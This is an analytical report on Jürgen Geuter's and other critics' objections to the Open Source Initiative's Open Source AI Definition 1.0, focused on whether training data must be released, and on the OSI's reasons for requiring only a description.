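# Jürgen Geuter's criticism of "open source AI" and the Open Source Initiative's definition

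## What the Open Source AI Definition requires

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) sets criteria for which artificial intelligence systems count as open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which has maintained the equivalent definition for software since 1998, released version 1.0 on 28 October 2024. By then, companies were already calling AI models "open" on very different grounds, and the European Union's AI Act included exemptions for open source AI. Much of the criticism of the definition concerns training data (the text, images or other material from which a model learns), which developers don't have to publish in full to meet the definition.

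Jürgen Geuter, who writes as tante, was one of the critics. According to Elevate's 2024 speaker profile, *Jürgen Geuter / tante (de)*, Geuter has a diploma in computer science with a minor in philosophy, and writes and speaks about the social consequences of digital technology. Silbersalz Festival's profile, *Jürgen Geuter*, also lists a role as research director in a studio for spatial new media, and advisory work for NGOs, political parties and the German parliament. Geuter's main post on open source AI came out on 16 October 2024, twelve days before version 1.0, so it responded to a draft of the definition.

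### Open source software

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and change. For many programs, a compiler then translates the source code into a form that computers can run but people can barely read. Someone who has only the compiled form can use the program but will struggle to find out how it works or to repair it. Under copyright, even someone who has the source code needs permission to copy or change it. An open source developer solves both problems by publishing the source code under a licence, which gives everyone legal permission to use, study, modify and share the program.

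The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) Open Source Definition sets out what an open source licence must allow and what must come with the program. Its second point, which matters most for AI, requires developers to supply source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program", as quoted in the OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. Without that condition, a developer could publish deliberately scrambled code and claim to have complied. A practical way to apply the condition is to ask which files the program's maintainers would open to change it.

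The Open Source Initiative (OSI) reviews licences, not programs, and evaluates them against the Open Source Definition in what it describes as an open community process. According to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the licences it approved in 2025 included one meant to remove doubts about how the popular MIT licence works under German law.

The news site FOSS Force says a licence is open source only if the OSI's board has approved it. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell rejected that view in *OSI AI* (2024), arguing that approval recognises openness that already exists, that the Open Source Definition never mentions the OSI, and that the OSI has turned down licences it thought met the definition because they duplicated others. The disagreement matters more for AI because the OSAID includes OSI approval in its requirements.

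### The parts of an AI model

Developers create a language model by training it on data, not by writing out rules for producing text. They collect the training data and write training code, which feeds the data to the model piece by piece. At each step the model predicts what comes next, and the code measures the error and slightly adjusts the model's weights to make a similar error less likely. The weights are the numbers that determine the model's output for a given input, and a large model has billions of them. After training, a separate and much simpler program, the inference code, applies the weights to what a user types.

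A computer can run the weights, as it can a compiled program, but a person learns very little by looking at them. Unlike a compiled program, though, they have no human-written original, as OpenForum Europe points out in its *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. The Open Source Initiative contrasts a language model with the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. People wrote the kernel, others can read it, and anyone can reliably rebuild the running version from the source. But even a language model's creators find it hard to get the same result from a repeated training run.

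The parts a developer releases determine what others can do with a model. With the weights and the inference code, a user can run the model on private hardware, pay any hosting company to run it, or train it further on additional data (fine-tuning). The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) acknowledges these benefits but notes that a user who wants to know why the model gives a certain answer has only the weights to examine. Training code shows how the developers made the model and lets another team apply the same method to its own data. With the training data, a researcher can check whether it included a given book, medical record or exam question. A researcher who has the data, the code and enough computing power can also change the data and train the model again.

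The same post gives an example of that last kind of work. Ai2, a research institute, publishes the full training data of its Olmo models along with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers inserted new facts into the data and watched the model memorise and forget them. With only the final weights, they could have fine-tuned the model on the new facts but not followed its learning through the original training.

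### The text of version 1.0

The definition opens with four freedoms adapted from free software. In the text that the Open Source Initiative publishes, an open source AI system is one that anyone may

- use for any purpose, without asking permission;
- study, including by inspecting its components;
- modify for any purpose, "including to change its output";
- share with others for any purpose, modified or not.

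The words "for any purpose" exclude any licence that restricts who may use a model or what for, such as Meta's licence for its Llama models. The freedoms also apply to each part of a system. A company that releases only weights and calls them "open source weights" must still supply the code used to produce them and information about the training data. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, described open source as a threshold that a system either passes or does not.

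Exercising these freedoms requires access to the "preferred form to make modifications", a phrase carried over from the software definition. For machine learning, the OSI defines this form as data information, code and parameters.

**Data information** is the component in dispute. The developer must publish "sufficiently detailed" information about the training data so that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". This must include a complete description of all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share; a list of all publicly available training data; and a list of all training data obtainable from third parties, including for a fee. Both lists must include directions for obtaining each item.

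For data that the developer cannot share, such as patient records, a description takes the place of the data. It must cover the data's origin, scope and characteristics, how the developer obtained, selected, processed and filtered it, and how it was labeled (given tags that tell a model what an example shows). According to the OSI's FAQ, a hospital should be able to use the description to assemble a dataset of identical structure from its own patients.

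The FAQ explains a "skilled person" as anyone with the current knowledge, experience and competence for the task, but it doesn't explain "substantially equivalent". The definitions at the end of the text cover only "AI system" and "machine learning", so it is unclear how closely the second system's behaviour must match the first's, or on which tasks. The hospital example suggests a loose standard, since a model trained on other patients would be the same kind of system but could easily make different errors.

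The FAQ also sorts training data into four classes:

| Class | What it covers | What the developer must do, according to the FAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, modify and reshare | Share it |
| Public | Data that others can inspect while it stays online | Say in full where to get it |
| Obtainable | Data that others can get, possibly for a fee | Say in full where to get it |
| Unshareable | Data that the developer cannot pass on, such as personal information | Describe it in detail |

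The first row goes beyond the definition. Version 1.0 does not require developers to hand over a dataset; descriptions and lists are enough. Yet elsewhere in the FAQ the OSI counts "all legally shareable data" as part of the preferred form, and its 2025 report refers to the complete training data, or information for reproducing it where distribution is impossible. The post of September 2026 is looser, with "either the training data or a detailed account" of how it was built. Suppose a company writes and owns its training texts and would rather not share them. Under the FAQ it must publish them, but under the definition a complete description seems to be enough, provided that it passes the skilled-person test. The definition is the text that the OSI's board approved, so its weaker requirement is probably the one that applies.

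**Code** is a stricter component. The developer must release the complete source code for training and running the system, with enough detail to fully specify how the data was processed and filtered and how the system was trained. This includes any tokenizer (which splits text into the units a model handles), training settings and testing code that the developer used. Software developers do not have to publish their compilers. The OSI explains that training code, unlike compilers, is not standardised, so a person without it could not build a variant of the system.

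**Parameters** are the weights and other configuration settings. Intermediate checkpoints appear in the text only as something that this "might include".

Code must be released under OSI-approved licences, and the data information and parameters under OSI-approved "terms". The OSI chose the vaguer word because it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights, and if it does not, there may be nothing to license. Developers may require modified versions to carry the same terms, as some software licences do. Half of the ten most-used open models in a Mozilla survey had an approved licence on their weights, but the OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) cautions that this does not mean they meet the OSAID.

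### How the OSI drafted it

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) started work on the definition in July 2022 with podcasts and panel discussions. By its own account, it proposed to its partners in early 2023 a drafting effort that would run through 2024 and finish in 2025. The partners found this too slow and feared that EU regulators would write a definition first, so the board set a deadline of October 2024. The board also required that the definition come with examples of existing systems that satisfied it, which ruled out from the start any standard that no current system could meet.

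Workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa settled the wording of the four freedoms in late 2023. In February 2024, to help decide which components to require, four groups of volunteers each took one system (Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia or OpenCV) and voted on which components a person needs to use, study, modify and share it. The OSI added up the votes and classified training code and parameters as "required", the code for preparing data as "likely required", and training datasets as "maybe required". It then chose, "arbitrarily" in its own word, to require the components ranked above datasets but not the datasets themselves, to find out whether such a definition would let in models that were clearly not open source, such as Llama. Draft 0.0.6, of 10 March 2024, incorporated the resulting requirements.

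The OSI first treated the omission of the datasets as a hypothesis, which it tested between May and July. Volunteers set out to review 13 systems. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed, which was roughly the division the OSI had hoped for. The test was weak because most reviewers could not find the documentation they needed to finish, and LLM360, the developer of Amber and CrystalCoder, certified its own models. The OSI says the results are not certifications of any kind.

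The position on training data remained, in the OSI's words, "the most contentious outcome" of the process. On 10 and 11 October 2024 the OSI brought 18 specialists to Paris to discuss how developers should design and license datasets, but the definition's release did not depend on their recommendations.

The last changes to the text tightened the data clause. The first release candidate of *The Open Source AI Definition* required "a detailed description" of all training data, while version 1.0 requires "the complete description". The final text also replaces the candidate's mention of "data cleaning" methods with processing and filtering. The code must now specify how the developer processed the data, whereas the candidate referred to processing the "Data Information". The OSI had already made all of these changes in the second candidate, whose three components match version 1.0 word for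 word. None of the changes made the data itself a requirement.

### Status in late 2026

The OSI never presented version 1.0 as final. Its November *Members Newsletter* (2024) promised improvements, and slides from its *2025 affiliates town hall* (2025) called the version "a conversation starter". The slides also gave a timetable for recording the major issues during 2025 and fixing them by the fourth quarter of 2026.

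Progress has been slower than that. The OSI changed its executive director, and its revenue fell from $1.09 million in 2024 to $667,000 in 2025, when it spent about $58,000 on its AI programme. In July 2026, *UN Open Source Week, AI Fellowship, and 2025 Annual Report* (2026) announced a fellowship through which the OSI would do most of its AI work from then on. The OSI then organised a series of small, off-the-record discussions. The invitation, *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), asked participants for their views on the future of the OSAID and gave October dates in Raleigh and Barcelona. On 10 November the OSI reported that it had hosted the first discussion.

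The OSI was therefore still collecting opinions in the quarter by which it had planned to fix the problems. Version 1.0 remains the current text. The website menu on the OSI's *ATO 2026* (2026), posted on 1 December, still lists "OSAID 1.0" as the definition.

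## Geuter's criticism and the case for requiring training data

Geuter's post of 16 October 2024, "Does Open Source AI really exist?", was not available for this report, so his views here come from a social media thread, the slides of a talk and two podcasts. The fuller arguments for requiring training data come from the critics Bruce Schneier, Paul Barker, Bradley Kühn and Stefano Zacchiroli. Geuter may have made some of the same arguments, but the available sources show only a little agreement between him and them.

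### What Geuter has said about openness

Around the end of October 2024, Geuter, posting as tante, asked other Mastodon users about a hypothetical change to the OSAID that would require all training data to be "available", meaning that people could open it at a web address. Much of the data might be YouTube videos or social media posts, some marked "all rights reserved". He asked whether a system trained on that material would still be open source in the sense the Open Source Definition intended. Another user said no. Geuter replied "I'd argue the same", but wanted to see how someone might reason differently.

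That is stricter than demanding access to the data. Geuter's aside that developers "only need to describe it" omits the lists of publicly available data that version 1.0 already requires. Requiring access to all training data would exclude models trained on patient records. Geuter leaned towards thinking that even full access would not be enough. Geuter gives no reason in the thread, though an obvious one is that being able to watch a video doesn't give anyone permission to copy, edit and share it, as an open source licence does for code.

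In the same thread, Geuter wrote that everyone should hate the OSI because its whole act is to "depoliticize Free Software", but that its definition matters because legislators might use it. The older free software movement, associated with the programmer Richard Stallman, treats control over one's own software as a matter of freedom. In the late 1990s, some of its members adopted the name "open source", partly to win over companies. A third user objected that the OSI took its definition almost directly from the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, and that it was ahistorical to call people of that era insufficiently radical. The objection is fair regarding the licence criteria, but Geuter's complaint makes more sense as a criticism of how the OSI presents them. The objector agreed that the OSI had wanted to remove the ideology.

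Geuter also discussed the definition with the writer Paris Marx on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. The Nation's listing for the episode, *The Corruption of Open Source* (7 November 2024), includes among the topics that the new definition "doesn't require being open about training data". The wording is the show's, so it confirms what Geuter criticized but not his reasoning.

On 23 January 2025 Geuter gave a talk at TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna, which was announced in TU Wien CAIML's *Talk and discussion with tante/Jürgen Geuter* (2025). The slides are published as tante (2025), *Glaubt nicht alles, was ihr glaubt* ("Don't believe everything you believe"), and their subtitle is about how old promises of open innovation get in the way. After a slide headed "Licences", Geuter asks who benefits most from them. On another slide he calls transparency without power "bullshit", and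 even harmful. Near the end he states that means are not ends and that many of "our means" don't necessarily contain the values "we" want. The slides contain only headings, without the accompanying argument, and don't mention the OSI. But they suggest that Geuter would not consider published training data sufficient in itself, since publication is a form of transparency.

Geuter's later remarks about conventional software are more explicit about power. In *Open Source-Software*, an episode of a German podcast on data sharing (dated 14 October 2025 in ZEVEDI's *Open source software*, 2025), Geuter told Dragomir and Schönfelder that open source projects had become dependent on large companies in two ways. Companies pay the people who do the work, and projects have adopted the companies' way of thinking about the internet. If Facebook finds what a project builds too small, Geuter said, that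 should be Facebook's problem. Geuter also noted that Microsoft owns both GitHub, where many projects keep their code, and Visual Studio Code, the editor in which many developers write it.

Geuter's remedy was for the EU to buy the Firefox browser and give it to a new public institution, funded by taxes and independent of companies, which would keep it free and open source. Firefox already has an open licence, so the proposal addresses a problem that licences don't solve. Geuter was not writing about AI models here, but applied to them, his reasoning would imply that a better definition can settle which models people may call open source without changing who can afford to build them.

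In an interview in the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the institute, argues that a few American and Chinese companies control so much of the infrastructure for AI that "open-source AI" is a false promise. Whittaker also wants the term, now based on "vibes", to return to a more technical meaning. Geuter expresses the same concern about concentrated power in known remarks, but there is no sign that Geuter thinks technical precision would help much.

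### Training data as source code

The security expert Bruce Schneier argued for requiring the training data in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* (2024). He called the OSAID "terrible" on the grounds that a neural network's training data is its source code, because "it's how the model gets programmed". A developer can change a network's behavior by changing the examples it learns from, just as a programmer changes a program's behavior by rewriting its source. On this view, the weights correspond to the compiled program, so a developer who publishes only the weights has not published the source.

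Put in steps, the argument runs:

1. A system is open source only if its developer releases it in the preferred form for modification.
2. For a trained model, the preferred form includes the training data. (The OSI denies this.)
3. A model released without its training data is therefore not open source.

The OSI can't easily reject the opening requirement, which it wrote into both its definitions. So the argument depends on whether people who want to change a model need the data itself or only a detailed description of it.

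In the OSI forum thread *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI*, a participant argued that withholding the data limits the freedom to modify a system, because many or most modifications are possible only with the data. The OSI had said that outsiders would be able to build on a system using "the same information as the original developers". The participant replied that the developers' information was the data, not a description of it.

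Someone replying to Geuter's Mastodon thread argued that without the data, people can modify a model only by fine-tuning it, and that calling this open source is like calling Windows open source because users can edit its registry, a database of settings. The comparison goes too far, because editing the registry leaves the Windows program unchanged, whereas fine-tuning changes a model's weights and can teach it a new task. But fine-tuning handles some changes badly. Suppose a hospital discovers that a tenth of the scans used to train a diagnostic model were mislabeled. A team with the data can correct those labels and train the model again. If the team has only the weights, it can train further on correct examples, but it cannot be sure that this removes the effects of the bad ones, and it may never learn that there were any.

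Weights are also more useful than a compiled program to someone who wants to make changes. AI developers routinely fine-tune existing weights, including their own, while programmers rarely edit compiled files if they have the source. Retraining a large model can cost far more than most people can afford. Under Schneier's post, a commenter named Garabaldi asked how useful open source is to someone who can't run the compiler. Another commenter, Winter, who otherwise defended the OSI's approach, answered that the option to rebuild a system with changes still keeps everyone "honest" and protects the freedom to innovate.

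This supports a narrower claim than Schneier's. Most developers would probably choose to work from the weights when modifying the finished model, but from the data when changing what it learned in the first place. A developer who withholds the data can make both kinds of change, while everyone else can make only the first. The source code requirement was meant to prevent this sort of inequality. I think that is a good reason to include the data in the preferred form, though it doesn't make data and source code the same thing.

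Schneier wrote in the post that the OSAID allows secret "mechanisms" as well as secret data, but version 1.0 requires the complete code, as the OSI's Stefano Maffulli pointed out in the comments. Schneier also accepted that some models, such as medical ones, depend on data that nobody can share, and proposed calling these "open weights". But that name would not distinguish a hospital that publishes all its code and a full account of its data from a company that publishes only its weights.

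Whether Geuter regards training data as source code is unknown.

### Barker's demand for complete data under an open licence

Paul Barker, who blogs about Linux and open source, wrote *The Open Source AI Definition is not fit for purpose* while version 1.0 was still a release candidate. He called for developers to release the complete training data under an open licence, not just provide access to it. This is the clearest overlap with Geuter, who also leaned towards saying that access is not enough if people can't freely reuse the data.

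Barker's technical argument is about experiments. To learn how a model would differ if its developer had left out part of the data, a researcher trains the model again without that part and compares the two. If the researcher has had to assemble a similar dataset from a description, the new model will differ because of both the missing part and the substituted data, and the researcher can't separate the two effects.

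Barker adds that people have the preferred form only if they can repeat the training and get exactly the same model. This is a very demanding standard, since even a model's creators struggle to meet it. The argument doesn't require exact reproduction. Random differences between runs tend to average out when a researcher trains several models, whereas a substituted dataset can shift every run in the same direction.

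Barker put the case to a session at OggCamp 2024, a British open source event, and most of those who spoke agreed. One person objected that training data resembles a programmer's private notes, which nobody expects an open source project to publish. Others rejected the analogy, and they seem right, because the training code reads the data, whereas a compiler never reads the programmer's notes.

Barker argues that the OSI left out the requirement because it would exclude every large language model. Developers scrape their data from the web because openly licensed collections are far too small, and Barker argues that copyright law would never let them redistribute that data, even if it lets them train on it. The OSI would then have had to say that no such model was open source, and Barker thinks it feared becoming irrelevant. The post contains no evidence of that motive, although the OSI's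 board did insist that some existing systems pass. The claim that every model would be excluded also depends heavily on requiring the data to be licensed, since Ai2 does publish Olmo's training data.

At OggCamp someone also warned that the definition would help lobbyists, and Barker added that Meta could use it to present its models as meeting a gold standard. This was unlikely for Llama, given Meta's restrictive licence. The warning applies better to a company that would publish its code and describe its data but wants to avoid questions about whether the people who made that data agreed to its use.

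### Kühn on haste and company influence

Three days after the release of version 1.0, Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software projects, objected that the public could not reproduce how developers build these systems. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Kühn (2024) attributed the problem to the OSI's insistence that some existing systems meet the definition. Kühn argued that this decision gave more influence to those who stood to profit if the OSI declared their systems open source.

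Kühn also named Microsoft's GitHub as the "Thought Leader" of the OSI's early work on AI. This shows that GitHub was involved, but not that it changed the text. Maffulli, replying to a similar accusation from Schneier, said that companies like Meta were "vehemently opposing" the definition. Of the five systems that passed the OSI's review, only Google's T5 came from a technology giant. But Kühn's point about the process holds regardless of what any company intended. If a definition has to fit existing systems, what their developers choose to withhold helps determine what it can require.

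Kühn's best evidence that the OSI acted hastily is the comparison with software. The Open Source Definition appeared at least twelve years after industry had widely adopted free programs such as the GNU C Compiler, and it drew on guidelines that Debian had developed independently. For AI, the OSI had only a few recent systems to study and no comparable outside text. Kühn thought this biased the OSI towards accepting whatever the first developers had done. Kühn also asked where painters, novelists and musicians were during the drafting, given that their work ends up in training data.

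Kühn expected the mistake to be hard to undo, because once companies relied on version 1.0, the OSI would struggle to tell them their systems no longer qualified. Kühn wanted the OSI to reissue the text as "recommendations" and planned to run for its board on that platform alone.

Kühn was less certain than Schneier or Barker about the data itself. Kühn believed that publicly available, freely licensed training data was the ideal and the preferred form for modification, but did not know whether it was the only way to respect users' rights. Training compresses the data into numbers and loses much of it, which Kühn considered philosophically much more complicated than compiling a program. Working out where to draw the line might take at least a decade. This uncertainty is as much a reason not to replace the OSAID immediately with Barker's definition as it is a reason not to treat the OSAID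 as settled.

Geuter and Kühn both worry about corporate influence on open source. Geuter's detailed remarks are about funding and tools for ordinary software. The available sources don't show whether Geuter also thinks the OSI moved too fast.

### Zacchiroli's proposals for separate labels

Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist, took part in the drafting as a volunteer and attended the OSI's Paris workshop on training data. Zacchiroli's lecture slides, *Free/Open Source Software in the Era of AI Hype* (2025), divide an AI system into training data, a training pipeline made of software and data, and weights, which are also data. Rules written for software therefore cover only part of the system.

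When it became clear that the OSI would not require access to training data, Zacchiroli tried instead to have labels distinguish AI systems by how available their training data was. Posting as zack (2024) in *Open Source AI is open-washing by any way of looking at it*, a discussion on the news site LWN, Zacchiroli described two proposals. One was to define two terms, such as "open weight" and "open source". The other was to keep a single term and add a level from 1 to 4, depending on whether the training data was open, public, obtainable or private.

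Those levels closely match the four classes of data in the OSI's FAQ, but under the OSI's definition a model trained on open data and one trained on private records can both be called open source AI. With levels, users could see at a glance whether retraining on the original data was possible, and the hospital's model would still be recognized. Adopting them would also mean giving up the idea of open source as a single threshold, which Maffulli has defended.

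Zacchiroli regretted losing the argument, but he thought the OSAID was better than nothing given the state of the AI industry, and he expected it to have a good effect on regulation. Geuter disliked the OSI but took its choices seriously because he also expected the definition to matter for legislation. No available source shows what Geuter thinks of separate labels.

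## The OSI's case for describing data instead of releasing it

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) acknowledges in its FAQ that openly shared data is the best way for people to study an AI system. It objects to requiring developers to publish their training data in order to call a system "open source", because they often have permission to train on data but not to share it. It also denies that training data is a model's source code, arguing that practitioners don't necessarily use the data when they modify a trained model.

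### Permission to train and permission to share

EU copyright law lets developers train on protected works, but the Open Source Initiative pointed out in its 2025 report that the law doesn't let them redistribute the copies. A company could lawfully train a model on a million news articles if the publishers hadn't opted out, but it would break the law by putting the same articles online for others to train on.

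Rights also differ between countries. The OSI gives the example of Michelangelo's David, over which the Italian state claims a form of copyright. Countries disagree about which works are in the public domain, too. A developer may feel safe using a dataset at home but be unable to assure users abroad that it is safe for them. In its FAQ, the OSI describes this as a lack of legal certainty more than a limit on sharing.

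The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, a post about draft 0.0.8, gives real cases of obstacles to releasing training data. The Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models, went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement that reached the US courts. Sharing it appeared to be legal in Japan, and its status in the EU was unclear. Dolma, the dataset behind Olmo, seemed to have the same legal weaknesses, although nobody had yet sued Ai2. In federated learning, many devices or institutions each train on their own data and send back only changes to the weights, so there is no assembled dataset to publish.

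The OSI asked whether, if the definition required the dataset, a model trained on data that is legal only in Japan would be open source only in Japan. It also asked whether a model would lose its status when its data went offline, and what would then happen to applications that used the model. A description avoids these problems because developers can keep publishing it after the data is gone, and others can replace the missing data with something similar. By the same reasoning, the OSI said that a model trained on posts licensed from Reddit would qualify if its developer disclosed enough for someone else to build a substantially equivalent system from the Reddit posts in Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

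Following this reasoning, the Open Source Initiative's FAQ sorts training data into four classes (open, public, obtainable and unshareable) by what the law lets a developer do with it. The OSI compares obtainable data, which may cost money, to a part that an open hardware builder has to buy. It concedes that public data becomes unavailable as links break, and it wants a description on record for when that happens. For unshareable data, the description has to be detailed enough for users to understand the system's biases.

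In *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a thread on the OSI's forum, a participant proposed requiring training data to be public but not openly licensed. A developer who trained on web pages could then point to them without needing permission to redistribute them. The participant noted that Amazon's cloud service hosts Common Crawl for free, which makes it hard to argue that such data is too dangerous for open source developers to use. The proposal addresses much of the copyright problem, but not pages that disappear or data that was never public.

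The legal argument therefore justifies an exception only for data that a developer can't share. Version 1.0 apparently goes further by letting a company that owns all its training data keep the data private and publish only a description. Neither EU copyright law nor the dispute over The Pile gives such a company a reason to withhold the data.

### Medical records and Indigenous knowledge

The OSI's main example of data that a developer should not share comes from medical AI. Suppose a hospital trains a model to find tumours in scans. Its patients agreed to this use but not to the publication of their scans. The hospital releases the weights, all the code and a detailed account of how it selected, processed and labelled the scans. A second hospital can then prepare its own patients' scans in the same way, train the model further and share the improved weights. If the definition required developers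 to release all their training data, neither hospital could call its model open source.

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which Richard Stallman founded, accepts that such cases exist. FOSS Force quotes the FSF as saying that developers may have valid moral reasons for withholding medical data, but that "we would describe the application as a whole as nonfree". Using the application could still be "ethically excusable". In the forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a participant replied that this is very similar to the OSI's position, because the FSF admits that withholding data can be acceptable. The two organisations agree about that but disagree about the label. The FSF has the stronger argument, because a researcher who wants to correct mislabeled scans can't do so if the hospital withheld them, whether for privacy or for profit.

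Schneier's label for such models, "open weights", would not show how much the hospital has disclosed. An intermediate name would make that clear without extending "open source" to systems whose data outsiders cannot examine.

The medical example also assumes that a hospital can safely release a model when it can't release the data, but people can sometimes extract training examples from a model. Federated learning has the same weakness.

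The OSI mentions Indigenous knowledge only briefly, saying that communities protect much of it through mechanisms that don't fit later systems of exclusive rights and sharing. For instance, a community might let only certain people learn a ceremony, whereas an open licence lets anyone use the material for any purpose. That is a good reason not to make developers publish recordings of the ceremony. But the OSAID also requires that anyone may use the model for any purpose, so a community that objects to open recordings could just as reasonably object to an open model that reproduces their contents. The OSI doesn't address this in its FAQ.

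### The fear of a tiny niche

The OSI also argues that a full-data rule would put open developers at a disadvantage to proprietary ones. In its post on data information, it said there were reasons to believe that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had trained on the same questionable material that The Pile and Dolma contain. It argued that proving this would be hard and expensive, whereas anyone could inspect an open dataset, so the most transparent developers ran the greatest legal risk. In its FAQ, the OSI predicts that a full-data rule would leave open source AI in a niche "tiny, even relative to the niche occupied by Open Source" in conventional software.

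Version 1.0 removes only part of this disadvantage, because a copyright owner looking for evidence would learn a lot from a complete description of the data and a list of its public sources.

A full-data rule also wouldn't stop anyone from training on any data or releasing the resulting model, only from calling the model open source. A standard isn't wrong just because it's hard to meet, and if few systems can meet it, it may be that few systems are open source. The OSI's own review gives little sign that the looser rule attracts developers who would otherwise keep their models closed. Of the five systems that passed, at least Pythia and OLMo came from developers who had trained on open datasets.

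Thierry Carrez, the vice chair of the OSI's board, made a related argument about cost the day after the release. He said that if only a handful of companies and governments can afford to rebuild models, rebuilding them is not a practical goal for open source AI, as Brockmeier reported in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (2024). In the comments under the article, the reader ballombe replied that people can rebuild small models on ordinary hardware, and that these are the important ones for understanding how models work. Another reader, josh, recalled that few people had computers or compilers in the early days of open source. Josh wrote that conditions improved, but that they don't improve when people weaken their values to match today's limitations.

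The OSI points out that Stallman's GNU project, which set out to write a free operating system, accepted compromises to get more open source tools. For example, it let free programs rely on the proprietary libraries of the system they ran on. But GNU's developers still published the full source code of their own programs, and they didn't call the proprietary libraries free, so their compromise is a better precedent for tolerating models with private data than for calling them open source.

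The size of the niche would depend on how good a model developers can train on openly licensed data. The OSI has become more hopeful about this. In its 2025 report, it welcomed EleutherAI's Common Pile, an open training dataset, and said that organisations like Ai2 were developing models entirely on open datasets.

### The comparison with reproducible builds

A program has a reproducible build if anyone who compiles its source code gets exactly the same file that the developer distributes. Users can then check that nobody has tampered with the compiled version. The Open Source Definition doesn't require this, and many open source programs lack it, but by requiring source code it makes reproducible builds possible. The Open Source Initiative says in its FAQ that data information similarly enables full reproducibility and transparency in AI without requiring them. Other bodies can demand more,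 as the Digital Public Goods Standard already does for software by adding requirements to the Open Source Definition.

This is a good answer to Barker's demand that outsiders be able to recreate exactly the same model, but a weaker one to people who only want the data. When an open source program fails to build reproducibly, the cause is often trivial, such as a timestamp that the compiler writes into the file, and a programmer who has all the source code can find and fix it. If a developer withholds training data, outsiders lack one of the inputs and can't even attempt the original training run. The Open Source Definition doesn't require developers to guarantee an identical result, but it has never let them replace some of the source files with a description.

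The OSI argues that a description still gives users a real choice. They can add unshareable data of their own, or collect the public data on the developer's lists and retrain the model without the private part. In *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI*, a participant objected that nobody can remove non-public data from a dataset they don't have. That is too strong for a model trained on a mixture of public and private data, since users could retrain it on the public part alone. But if most of the data was private, they would have little left to train on. The lists also don't help users who want to remove only some of the private records, such as those from a faulty scanner.

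Someone also has to judge whether a description is good enough. In another forum thread, *The Open Source(ish) AI Definition (OSAID)*, a participant who defended some ambiguity in the definition admitted that developers could exploit it to claim compliance falsely. The participant added that the software definition is also ambiguous, but that the OSI's licence reviews fill the gaps. AI systems will get no equivalent review, because the OSI has said that it will review legal documents but not individual systems. Outsiders may also have no way to compare a description with data they have never seen, whereas a licence reviewer can read the whole licence.

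### What supporters endorsed

OpenForum Europe, which promotes openness in technology policy, endorsed the definition at its launch. It particularly welcomed the OSI's decision to treat open source as a yes-or-no matter, arguing that degrees of openness would obscure whether people have the four freedoms. It also supported data information, which it thought should let a user study a model for unwanted bias and work out how to remove it. The group expected the necessary level of detail to change with the technology, but considered the current level "good enough" for the main cases.

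A description of the data can reveal some biases, such as nine tenths of a hospital's scans coming from men. It is less useful for finding errors that the developer missed. The OSI says transparency lets people check for data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in the training data. But a security team would probably need the data itself to find those examples.

Open Future, a European think tank, was more critical. It had worked with the OSI on data sharing, so it was not a detached observer. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024) calls the data rule the correct choice from AI developers' perspective, because there isn't enough open data to train large models. Alek Tarkowski and Paul Keller, who wrote the paper, valued the rule as a minimum standard of transparency at a time when companies were disclosing less. They took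 Meta's public disagreement with the definition as a sign that the definition was already pressuring companies that misuse the term.

But Tarkowski and Keller rejected several of the OSI's other positions. They agreed that training data isn't an exact equivalent of source code, but argued that "open source" can only apply to AI by analogy, and that training data is the component most like a source. They would have preferred to reserve "open source" for systems with open data and give the OSAID's standard another name. They also thought tiers would settle the dispute most easily. Failing that, they thought the OSI could at least have mentioned open data as an optional way to meet the transparency requirement.

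They were less sure that a data requirement would lead developers to publish more. It would give developers an incentive to release data they are withholding for commercial reasons, but if most unpublished data can't legally be shared, the requirement would exclude systems while making little more data available.

Open Future and OpenForum Europe thus supported the same text but disagreed about tiers. In the forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a participant sided with OpenForum Europe, warning that formal degrees of openness help openwashers. The participant compared such degrees to Microsoft's Shared Source Initiative of the early 2000s, which let outsiders see some of the company's code, often on restrictive terms. The risk is real if every tier has "open source" in its name, but much smaller if a system has to pass a fixed test for the name and the tiers only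 add detail.

### The OSI's account of the debate since release

At the board's question session in October 2024, Pamela Chestek said that nobody disagreed with the principles behind the definition, only with their implementation, which she expected to change. This understates the disagreement, since critics such as Schneier think withholding the data violates the principle. Another board member, Tracy Hinds, acknowledged that people in the OSI's traditional community felt let down.

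The OSI then put more emphasis on data. Its *Open Data and Open Source AI* argues that AI is truly open only if outside developers can work with everything its creators had, including the data. That is hard to reconcile with a definition that accepts a description of the data instead. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025), a white paper written in partnership with the OSI, proposed moving beyond open data to data commons, in which a community shares data under its own rules. This could make more data available to developers without requiring that everyone be free to use it for any purpose.

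On 29 May 2026, digital ministers from the G7 countries approved a non-binding "Vision" for describing open AI. Under its terms, developers of open source AI must release the full training data except where sharing is "legally or technically impossible", and must provide data information about whatever they withhold. The hospital could still call its model open source, but a company that preferred to keep its data private could not. A separate category, "Open Source AI with Open Data", has no such exception.

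OSI staff spent three months helping draft and negotiate the document. The Open Source Initiative (2026) said the criteria broadly follow the OSAID but acknowledged that they restrict the exceptions to publishing data. The ministers also declared that openness "is not binary", although the OSI had long defended a single threshold. The OSI has not added the stricter data rule to its own definition.

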